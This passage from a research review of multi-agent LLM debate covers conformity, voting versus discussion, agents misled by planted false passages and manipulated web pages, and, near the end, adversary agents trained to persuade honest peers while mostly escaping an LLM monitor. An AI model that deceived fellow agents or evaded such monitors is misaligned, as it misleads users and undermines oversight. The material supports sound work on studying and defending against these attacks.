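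Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions. Where the first answers had differed, three debaters ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents reflecting alone. By the end, 94 to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reflected alone. In 70 to 90% of the debating groups, no agent changed its answer after the first exchange, which fits the earlier finding that a reader often settles on a peer's answer before writing any reasoning. The later rounds mainly added text supporting answers the agents already shared.

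### Repetition as evidence

Two theoretical accounts explain why a group might behave in this way. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from the idea that a model infers an underlying concept, θ, from the text in its prompt and then writes a response that fits that concept. For the van, one concept might be that each speed counts by the time spent at it, and another that each counts by the distance covered. The probability of an agent's next response is then proportional to

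Σ_θ P(response | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · P(message 1 | θ) · … · P(message n | θ).

The first three factors describe what the agent would write alone. Each peer's message then multiplies the weight of every concept by the probability of that message under the concept. Suppose Agent B's odds are 9 to 1 for the correct concept after reading only the question, and each message arguing for 45 is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the correct one. One such message reduces the odds to 9 to 2, three reduce them to 9 to 8, and a fourth reduces them to 9 to 16. The odds now favour the wrong concept, even though the fourth message may have added nothing to the first.

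Estornell and Liu use this formula to prove that as the number of similar messages grows, the reader's response comes to depend only on the concept behind them and not on the question. They also prove that among identical agents, the chance that another round changes the favoured concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. A third theorem shows that the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception, meaning that they find the same wrong concept more plausible than the right one on most questions of some kind. Adding agents is unlikely to help, because models trained on similar data tend to have the same misconceptions.

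To test how repetition affects an agent's answer, Estornell and Liu had some of eleven agents give a randomly chosen answer and the rest a different one, then showed all eleven responses to another agent. The more often the chosen answer appeared, the more likely that agent was to repeat it. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, which are all now old. In the full debates, GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 53% when working alone to 88% after ten rounds among six copies. Estornell and Liu compared the debates with single answers and not with votes, so the result doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having six attempts.

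Real debates differ from this model in several ways. The first two theorems describe what happens as the number of agents or messages grows without limit, whereas most debates have three to six agents. The formula also assumes that once an agent has inferred a concept, the wording of the question and messages has no further influence, so it can't represent an agent that rejects a conclusion because it found the faulty step in a rationale. It also treats the messages as independent evidence, which is false after the first round, when each agent has read the others' messages. This last assumption may still describe how models behave, because an agent that can't tell copies from independent judgments will count each copy as further evidence.

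### Why exchange alone need not help

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reaches a more neutral conclusion from a simpler model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so that each is right 70% of the time. If all three answer correctly, the weights become 10 and 3, and each agent's chance of being right next time rises to 77%. If all three answer wrongly, the weights become 7 and 6, and the chance falls to 54%. Averaged over every possible outcome, the chance is still 70%. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief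 in the right answer is a martingale whenever the average belief among the agents it reads equals its own, as it does for identical agents that all read one another. Under that condition, a single debate can make an agent more or less accurate, but the average effect is zero.

The vote, by contrast, is more accurate than the individual agents. If the right answer is the most likely one, even by a small margin, a vote over enough independent agents almost always picks it. In this model, discussion slightly reduces that advantage. In the example, a majority is right 78.4% of the time before the exchange and 78.0% after it, because all three agents have added the same counts to their weights. If they start with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, so that their peers' answers count for far more, the second vote is right only 74.5% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the agents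 now tend to be right or wrong together.

In tests on seven sets of questions, five agents did better by voting than by debating:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of nine debate designs | 73.8% | 69.9% |

The theory doesn't explain all of these results. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before any debate. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, it was right 67% of the time, well below the 81% of a single agent. A process that leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged could hardly produce such a fall. Part of the cause may be that some responses were cut off. Batra and colleagues note that Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens. In Batra and colleagues' own tests with a newer Qwen model, the same limit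 cut off 28 to 50% of responses before the final answer.

The theory's main simplification is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a right answer never attracts more support than a wrong one with the same number of backers. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, however, GPT-4o agents were modestly more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one. The theorem's condition can also fail when agents read only some of their peers, as in a line or a ring, or when they differ in ability. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a mixed-ability group can still be a martingale.

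Later work has extended the model so that debate can improve agents' beliefs. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique that each agent makes after reading its peers' responses, and shows that belief in the right answer rises on average if the critique tends to point towards the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that weighting answers by confidence has the same effect, provided that confidence tracks correctness. It also shows that more varied first answers raise the chance of success at the start but don't make belief in the right answer rise on average during the debate.

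Choi and colleagues used the answer key to estimate how much such a drift could improve accuracy. Once an agent had given the right answer, the software held it to that answer for the rest of the debate, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to as much as 84%. Without the key, they had agents keep or adopt the majority's answer from the previous round. That improved on ordinary debate but reached only about 76%, slightly less than the plain vote. Discussion could therefore improve accuracy considerably, but this would require some signal of correctness that the agents' own answers don't supply.

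### Stronger agents among weaker ones

Combining different models should make their errors less alike, but it also exposes the better models to arguments from worse ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which answered 83%, 56% and 34% of general exam questions correctly on their own. The table gives the percentage of majority answers that were right before and after two rounds of debate.

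| Team | Common sense | General exams | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

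Replacing one Llama agent with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the damage debate did to the Llama team. With a Mistral agent on the team, GPT-4o-mini's small gains from debate became small losses, though differences of a point or two are within the margin of error. On the common-sense questions, all ten teams Wynn and colleagues tested did worse after debating. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and did so most often when no peer agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues compared debate with the first vote but not with self-reflection, so some of those changes might have happened without debate.

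Teams of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved after discussion on two of the three subjects. Their first vote had been poor because the two weaker Llama agents could outvote GPT-4o-mini, and discussion gave it a chance to persuade them. But the team reached only 68.0% on the exam questions, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini on its own. Someone who knows which agent is best could ask that agent alone or give its vote more weight.

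Speaking order also affects whether a strong agent prevails. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) paired two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model and had them speak in turn for four rounds. The study tested ten such pairings on about 800 multiple-choice questions, changing only whether the strong agent spoke before or after the other two.

| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
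|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's answer prevails in disagreements | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Final majority is right | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In this arrangement, only the first speaker forms a judgment without reading anyone else's. The second weak agent has read the first one's answer before giving its own, so if the two match, they may amount to little more than one opinion by the time the strong agent speaks. Speaking first matters here because the final answer is decided by majority vote, not by the last speaker. Xu and colleagues counted a disagreement only if the two sides had given different answers when asked separately and the debate ended on one of those answers, which left about 45% of the questions. The disadvantage of speaking last was smaller when the strong model was much better than the weak one.

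Giving the strong agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues instructed a strong agent that spoke last to be less agreeable, it prevailed in 68.4% of disagreements and accuracy rose to 68.1%. When they also instructed the weak agents to be more agreeable, the strong agent prevailed in 71.4% of disagreements, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The weak agents were apparently right often enough to be worth listening to. Debate in either speaking order was also more accurate than the strong agent alone, which averaged 62.3%, though the strong agent alone had only one attempt and each debater had four turns.

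### Overturning a wrong majority

Discussion can recover a correct answer that only a minority gave, which a vote can't do. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) examined how often this happens with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents read a statement from each character and work out who is who. The standard team had three different small commercial models. Each model first proposed a full solution separately, then the team debated the characters one at a time, and the models could revise their solutions after each debate.

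| Puzzles solved completely | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| After debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |

These gains are among the largest reported for debate, but they have several possible causes. The first vote was a weak baseline. On the four-character puzzles, the average agent had solved 35.3% alone, twice as many as the vote, so weaker agents were presumably outvoting a stronger one. The protocol also took the agents through the puzzle step by step, which could help even an agent working alone, and Wu and colleagues describe no self-reflection control. If the agents did not reach a majority on a character, GPT-5, a much stronger model, could break the tie.

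Individual agents had difficulty resisting a mistaken group. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the teams, in only 3.6%. These corrections were rare, but in a statistical model of the debates they had the strongest positive association with the final score, and the association grew with puzzle size. Part of this association is arithmetic, since moving agents from a wrong majority to the right answer is the most direct way to change a failing vote.

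Teams also finished with more correct answers when their first proposals had produced no clear majority. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that an initial majority usually became the final answer, whether right or wrong. Without a majority to follow, agents may be influenced more by the arguments. Letting the agents see one another's confidence or debate a second time made no clear difference.

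### When discussion beats the first vote

A discussion can improve on a vote only if at least one agent has the right answer or finds it along the way. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) that formalises this condition. The theorem uses a model based on underlying concepts, like that of Estornell and Liu. In this model, a response that strongly fits the true concept raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round, and under further conditions the debate can be more accurate than the first vote. Whether the right answer then spreads depends on how well the other agents recognise a sound argument.

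In one large experiment, debate produced more correct answers than keeping the first vote would have. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of one of 14 models. A correct majority became wrong in 251 debates (a collapse), and a wrong majority became correct in 804 (a correction). The net gain from debate was 553 correct answers, or about 8% of the debates.

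That is far more than the single point Batra and colleagues found, and the tasks may explain much of the difference. MMLU-Pro questions are hard and offer up to ten options, so first votes are often wrong and leave more to correct. When three agents gave three different answers, Li and colleagues took the one that came first in the alphabet. Such ties decided about a tenth of the majorities in the part of the data they released. Discussion turns many of these ties into real majorities, which probably accounts for some of the 804 corrections. Extra attempts are a less likely explanation, at least for models that reason at length before answering. In a follow-up with those models, debate produced more correct answers than private revision did from the same starting answers.

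The risk of collapse varies widely between models. Debate overturned none of the correct majorities for the one DeepSeek model tested, 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 5% and 48% for six Qwen models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, so their overturn rates differ because of which answers they gave up. Over 200 questions, three copies of GLM-4.6 lost six correct majorities and repaired five wrong ones, so their accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.5%.

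Giving agents different instructions can help on some subjects and not on others. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and mathematician. On medical questions, the copies scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% when they voted without debating. On school maths, with a different set of roles, they scored 80.3% after the same form of debate and 93.7% when they only voted.

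It is hard to stop only the debates that are about to go wrong, because early signs don't distinguish them well from the others. Li and colleagues found that 149 of 253 collapses began in the first round of discussion, and that disagreement at that stage preceded corrections as well as collapses. They designed a rule to stop the debate and return the first vote whenever a model's answers to test prompts suggested a high risk of collapse. When they tuned the rule on the other models, counting lost corrections as well as prevented collapses, it never stopped a debate.

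## What happens when honest agents read false evidence

An agent can reason carefully and still reach a wrong answer if it starts from a false document. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, every agent follows the debate protocol and none tries to deceive the others, but some have a misleading passage in their prompts. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the same risk for agents that research questions on the web, where they can find credible-looking falsehoods even when no one is attacking the agents.

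### The MINT passages

Becker and colleagues built MINT, a collection of 10,278 passages, from 1,142 questions in three existing test sets. The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. In ETHICS it is to judge whether most people would consider an action ethical, and in Complex Web Questions (CWQ) it is to find facts that take several steps to find. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote a plain false statement for each question and then rewrote it in eight ways, including as clickbait, rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory.

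Llama had instructions not to give the wrong answer outright, so many passages mislead only indirectly. One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia. According to the false passage, the country with code 856 has a long-running cultural exchange with Vietnam, which leads tourists to confuse the two countries' codes. A reader might conclude that the answer is Laos, whose code is 856, although the passage never mentions it.

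Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, judged whether each passage contradicted the correct answer and supported a wrong one. Both judges confirmed both points for only 27% of the CWQ passages and 37% of the ETHICS passages. WinoGrande sentences describe invented situations, which a false statement can hardly contradict, so for that dataset the judges only had to agree that the passage supported the wrong option. Both judges confirmed this for 48% of the plain false statements.

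The debates use only plain false statements that passed this check, which leaves 98 CWQ questions, 114 ETHICS questions and 183 WinoGrande questions. Human annotators also read 385 passages and checked whether each kept its false statement and assigned style, but not whether it was misleading.

### One agent with a false passage

Becker and colleagues first gave the passages to single agents running on Llama-3.3, GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS. The prompt introduced each passage as extra information, with no hint that it might be wrong. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost after reading the plain false statement.

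| Test set | Questions | Llama-3.3 | GLM-4.7 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | All | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| CWQ | Passed the check | 13 | 21 | 21 |
| ETHICS | All | 27 | 43 | 32 |
| ETHICS | Passed the check | 57 | 81 | 69 |
| WinoGrande | All | 17 | 29 | 24 |
| WinoGrande | Passed the check | 29 | 48 | 42 |

The debates therefore test unusually effective passages, and everyday errors in retrieved documents may do less harm. However, Llama-3.3 was the least effective of the three models at writing misinformation. On the full set of WinoGrande questions, GPT-OSS lost 24 points after reading Llama's statements and about 50 after reading its own or GLM-4.7's.

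The harm came from false content that was relevant to the question. Neutral filler, a Wikipedia passage on another topic and a false passage written for a different question each changed accuracy by at most 6 points. The one exception was GLM-4.7, which lost 19 points on ETHICS after reading an irrelevant false passage. Style mattered much less than content. Compared with the plain statement, the clickbait version lowered the odds of an error by about a third, and the fake news version raised them by about 28%.

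### Three agents, some with the passage

In the debates, three copies of a model speak in a fixed order for three turns. Each agent reads the discussion so far and either agrees with the current solution or explains its objection and proposes a better one. The software gives the same false passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents, chosen at random for each question. The agents then vote anonymously, with up to two more turns if there is a tie.

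The results for GLM-4.7 on ETHICS show how these debates differ from the exposure-matched baseline, in which equally exposed agents vote without discussion:

| Agents with the passage | Vote without discussion | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| One | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Two | 38.6% | 59.6% |
| Three | 20.2% | 44.2% |

Without discussion, accuracy barely changes when one agent has the false passage, because the other two outvote it. Accuracy collapses when two agents have it. With discussion, the decline is more gradual, because a single misinformed agent sometimes wins the vote and a group with two misinformed agents sometimes still reaches the correct answer.

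The debate's accuracy on these questions was 77.8%, well above the 23% for a single GLM-4.7 sample with the passage but below the baseline's 85.1%. The other models and test sets mostly show the same pattern. The next table gives the debate's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points.

| Test set | Model | One agent with the passage | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Llama-3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
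| CWQ | GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| CWQ | GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| ETHICS | Llama-3.3 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| ETHICS | GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| ETHICS | GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande | Llama-3.3 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| WinoGrande | GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| WinoGrande | GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on ETHICS it was worse for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was better in most cases, by up to 24 points. Llama-3.3 on WinoGrande was the clear exception, because discussion made it less accurate no matter how many agents had the passage. When no agent had the passage, debate and the baseline scored about the same, but debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question and the baseline used fewer than 5,000.

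The recovery with three misinformed agents is hard to explain as correction by better-informed peers, because there were none. The agents may have noticed problems with the passage when they read one another's arguments, or simply on a second attempt. Becker and colleagues describe no self-reflection control that would separate these explanations. The prompts also differ: the passage directly follows the question in the baseline, but is part of the description of the agent's role in the debate, where it may carry less weight. The recovery was only partial, as debates in which all three agents had the passage ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

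True information also spread from one agent to the others. On WinoGrande, giving a true, relevant passage to one agent raised the group's accuracy by 3 to 5 points, which was 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent caused 25 to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. This advantage for true information was less clear on the other test sets. On CWQ it was smaller, and GLM-4.7 didn't show it. On ETHICS the groups were already right so often that a true passage could raise their accuracy only slightly.

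### How the false answer spreads

In 30 to 64% of debates, depending on the model and test set, the agent with the passage gave the passage's wrong answer in its first message. In those debates, it disagreed with any given peer 50 to 93% of the time, whereas two agents without the passage disagreed with each other 7 to 39% of the time.

When the agent with the false passage disagreed with its peers, it was no more persuasive than other agents. Peers that disagreed with it in the first turn had adopted its answer by the second in 10 to 32% of cases, compared with 26 to 71% when the dissenter was an agent without the passage. Part of this gap arises because a dissenter without the passage usually has the correct answer. Between the second and third turns, Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of dissenter.

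The false answer spreads because the misinformed agent disagrees with its peers more often, which gives it more chances to persuade them. Suppose it disagrees with 80% of its peers and persuades a quarter of those, while an ordinary agent disagrees with 15% of its peers and persuades half of those. In every 100 encounters, the misinformed agent then changes 20 answers and the ordinary agent changes 7 or 8, even though the ordinary agent is twice as likely to persuade a peer who disagrees with it. In the actual debates, peers switched to the misinformed agent's answer 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for an agent without the passage.

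Peers that initially disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Some of this difference comes from how the experiment counts adoption. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the peers that disagree have already read its argument and rejected it once, whereas when it speaks last, they give their first answers before reading it.

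Agents without the passage rarely corrected the one that had it. In further WinoGrande debates with five agents, misinformed agents that started with the wrong answer ended with the right one only 10 to 36% of the time. For Llama-3.3, the rate rose from 15% with two better-informed peers to 36% with four, but a larger majority did not help GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS in the same way. When these groups answered correctly, it was mostly because the majority outvoted the misinformed agents rather than convincing them.

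### Voting compared with the last speaker's answer

Becker and colleagues also scored each debate under a consensus rule that takes the last speaker's answer. With one misinformed agent among three, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule on ETHICS for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so decided the answer alone.

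With three misinformed agents, the last-speaker rule matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points. The last speaker has read the whole exchange and can act on an objection in it. A vote among misinformed agents mostly counts the same mistake several times. In the five-agent debates, the last-speaker rule did at least as well as voting in nearly every combination, but for GLM-4.7 this was largely because the software couldn't read some of its votes.

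Designers should therefore prefer voting if they expect a false document to reach only a few agents. They have some reason to prefer the last speaker's answer if they expect it to reach most of them, but they seldom know how many it will reach. The results also come from groups of identical models that spoke in the same order in every turn.

### A warning and a late verifier

Becker and colleagues tested two defences. The simpler one is a single sentence in every agent's instructions, which warns that any extra information may be unreliable and tells the agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task before relying on it.

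When all three agents had the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under the last-speaker rule. The exception was Llama-3.3 on CWQ. On WinoGrande, the warning raised GPT-OSS from 48% to 65% under voting, still well below the 85% it scored with no false passage. When only one agent had the passage, the warning helped less, because the other two agents already outvoted it in most cases.

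A warning could also make agents distrust good information. Under voting, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3 when the passage was true or there was none, and no single change was distinguishable from chance. But when all three agents had a true passage on CWQ, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points in every model. With only 98 questions, the experiment can't rule out a small real loss. Under the last-speaker rule, GLM-4.7 lost 7 points on WinoGrande when there was no passage and 5 when all three agents had a true one.

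The other defence adds a verifier agent, which reads the finished discussion, lists every claim that the question doesn't support, and comments on how plausible each one is. The debaters see this list before they state their final answers and vote. In tests with one misinformed agent, the list changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never clearly raised accuracy compared with a rerun of the same final stage without the list. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7.

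Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, because the verifier reports after the agents have committed to answers. Its instructions may also have contributed, since they cover every claim from outside the question, including the background facts behind a correct answer as well as the false passage. The verifier also could not look anything up, so it had to judge these claims from its own knowledge.

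### How models judge a document's credibility

A warning to be sceptical can help only if models can tell a credible document from a poor one. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested this with real web pages on contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and recorded which side its answer took. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early Claude.

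For most of the models, the paragraph more closely related to the question tended to win. Scientific references and a more neutral tone, which make a text more credible to people, had no effect or made the paragraph less likely to win. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question made it considerably more likely to win. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. In the MINT results, relevance also mattered far more than style for newer models.

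Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had only the text to judge by. Later researchers have included information about the source. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes systems that give less weight to unreliable sources, based on scores assigned in advance or on contradictions between documents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' own preferences among sources can completely override a document's content, and that simple instructions often fail to change these preferences.

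Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preferences in 13 open-weight models. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

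Repetition reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two copies of a table from social media and varied how they labelled the copies:

| How social media users support the claim | Average shift towards the claim |
|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different users | 34 points |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30 points |
| One copy, naming both users | 6 points |

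The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many users it came from. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as a copy from a second user. Agents that quote or paraphrase a false passage in a debate show their peers more copies of it, which may make it more persuasive in the same way. This is an extrapolation, because Schuster and colleagues had the models choose immediately, without reasoning.

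Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same answer with and without repeated text. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79% in the two comparisons they report. They don't know whether the improvement carries over to more realistic documents.

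Agents that search for their own evidence could in principle protect themselves by reading more widely. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do this. The researchers built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total, so that models could not answer from memory, and let agents search and read almost without limit. In half of the trials, the software placed one detailed false article at the top of the first search results.

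| Accuracy | Ordinary results | False article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Several true articles contradicted the false one, and a small group of people using the same search tool still answered 93% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 made about 6.5 searches and page reads per question whether or not the false article was there, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. Shah and Ozgur put the false article only in first place, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its rank from that of its content. The OpenAI models are also now old, and the agents had no instructions to compare sources.

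Newer models vary widely in how often they pass on false claims. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models web pages that an attacker had manipulated and counted how often the models passed on the attacker's claims as recommendations. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The software around the model also mattered, but the same setup made some models more vulnerable and others less.

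In a group, the number of agents that find the same false page also matters. Agents that send similar queries to one search engine will often get the same top result, so a single false page can reach all of them. The group then has no unexposed majority to outvote the error, as in the MINT debates where all three agents had the passage.

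## What a single dishonest debater can do

In the van example, Agent A reached 45 by mistake. Suppose instead that somebody instructed it to argue for 45 whatever its peers write, while Agents B and C follow the protocol honestly. Agent A can only send messages and cast its own vote. Most experiments on dishonest debaters use this setup. One participant, called the adversary, defends a wrong answer that the experimenter chose, and nobody tells the others that one of them is lying.

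An adversary is harder to deal with than an agent that has read a false document. Some of the misinformed agents in Becker and colleagues' debates switched to the right answer, which an adversary never does as long as it follows its instructions.

A dishonest debater can lower a group's accuracy in two ways, because its own vote is always wrong and its arguments may persuade other voters. In a small group, the wrong vote alone can lower accuracy a lot. Suppose honest agents are each right on 80% of two-choice questions and err independently. A majority of three honest agents is right 89.6% of the time. If an adversary replaces one of them, the majority is right only if both remaining agents are, which happens 64% of the time. This loss of about 26 points involves no persuasion, so an experiment on persuasion has to separate it from the effect of the discussion.

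### Lost accuracy and growing agreement

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, used two measures that separate an adversary's persuasion from the effect of its own vote. The first is the change in the majority's accuracy between the first vote and the last. The adversary votes both times, so the effect of its vote largely cancels out. The second is the change in agreement, the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. If the adversary is persuading its peers, accuracy should fall and agreement should rise.

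Each debate had three agents and three rounds, and in the first round the agents answered separately. The four tasks were general exam questions (MMLU), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA) and questions about Supreme Court cases (SCALR). Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in agreement, in percentage points.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | SCALR |
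|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3 / −10 | −6 / −10 | −6 / −5 | +9 / −6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −26 / +40 | −30 / +28 | −20 / +40 | −22 / +35 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12 / +33 | −25 / +39 | −23 / +43 | −14 / +42 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9 / +18 | −23 / +20 | −12 / +27 | −9 / +30 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 / +19 | −9 / +10 | −9 / +23 | −11 / +23 |

In the GPT-3.5 debates on TruthfulQA, the share of honest agents giving the adversary's answer rose by about 40 percentage points from start to end. That increase includes any change that would have happened without an adversary, but most of the honest teams that Wynn and colleagues tested moved by only a few points.

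With GPT-4o, by contrast, agreement with the adversary fell on all four tasks, and on two of them the group became more accurate during the discussion. Because GPT-4o played both the adversary and its peers, it may have been good at resisting wrong arguments, bad at making them, or both.

Amayuelas and colleagues also varied the number of agents and rounds in the debates on TruthfulQA. In debates of up to nine rounds, honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. With up to six agents, the group scored higher overall, as expected when one bad vote counts for less, but its accuracy still fell by about the same proportion from round to round. Adding agents therefore offsets the dishonest agent's vote much better than it offsets that agent's influence on the others.

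### Selecting and training better arguments

The adversaries in the table sent the first argument they produced. Amayuelas and colleagues also had the adversary draft several arguments at each step and send the one a second model ranked most convincing. On TruthfulQA, this made the change in accuracy 7 to 8 points worse for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. But agreement with the adversary barely changed for GPT-4o and rose by 10 points less than before for GPT-3.5, so it isn't clear that the selected arguments persuaded more agents to adopt the adversary's answer. Giving the adversary background text about the question helped the GPT-4o adversary a little and slightly weakened the GPT-3.5 one.

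Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that one adversary lowered their systems' accuracy by 10 to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Selecting among arguments and adding retrieved text, which designers use to make honest agents more accurate, both strengthened the adversary's effect. Even poor-quality retrieved text did so, because it made a flawed argument look better supported.

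Other researchers have trained models to persuade. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learned by trial and error, over about 52,000 conversations, to change a single listener's answer. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to sway a whole group, mostly by having it practise on a simulation of the honest agents. They then compared several adversaries, each debating three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents on the same 400 MMLU-Pro questions.

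| Adversary | Honest agents' accuracy | Debates in which a monitor identified the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| Untrained model | 61.0% | not reported |
| Best of several arguments (method of Amayuelas and colleagues) | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Best of several arguments (method of Kraidia and colleagues) | 56.4% | 30.0% |
| Persuader trained by Bozdag and colleagues | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| Adversary trained by Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% |

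These figures count only the honest agents' answers, so the drops can't come from the adversary's own vote. Selecting among arguments added 3 to 5 points to an untrained model's damage, and training added far more. Most tests have used an ordinary model with hostile instructions, so they probably underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

The monitor, another language model, read the transcript to identify the adversary. It found the persuader trained by Bozdag and colleagues in more than half of the debates but usually missed the one trained by Ju and colleagues. It also flagged an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no adversary, so a flag would be weak evidence that an agent is an adversary.

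Part of the damage in these debates may be due to one of the three honest agents having been prompted to be suggestible. The trained adversary also knew its peers' instructions, although rewording those instructions made little difference to the results.

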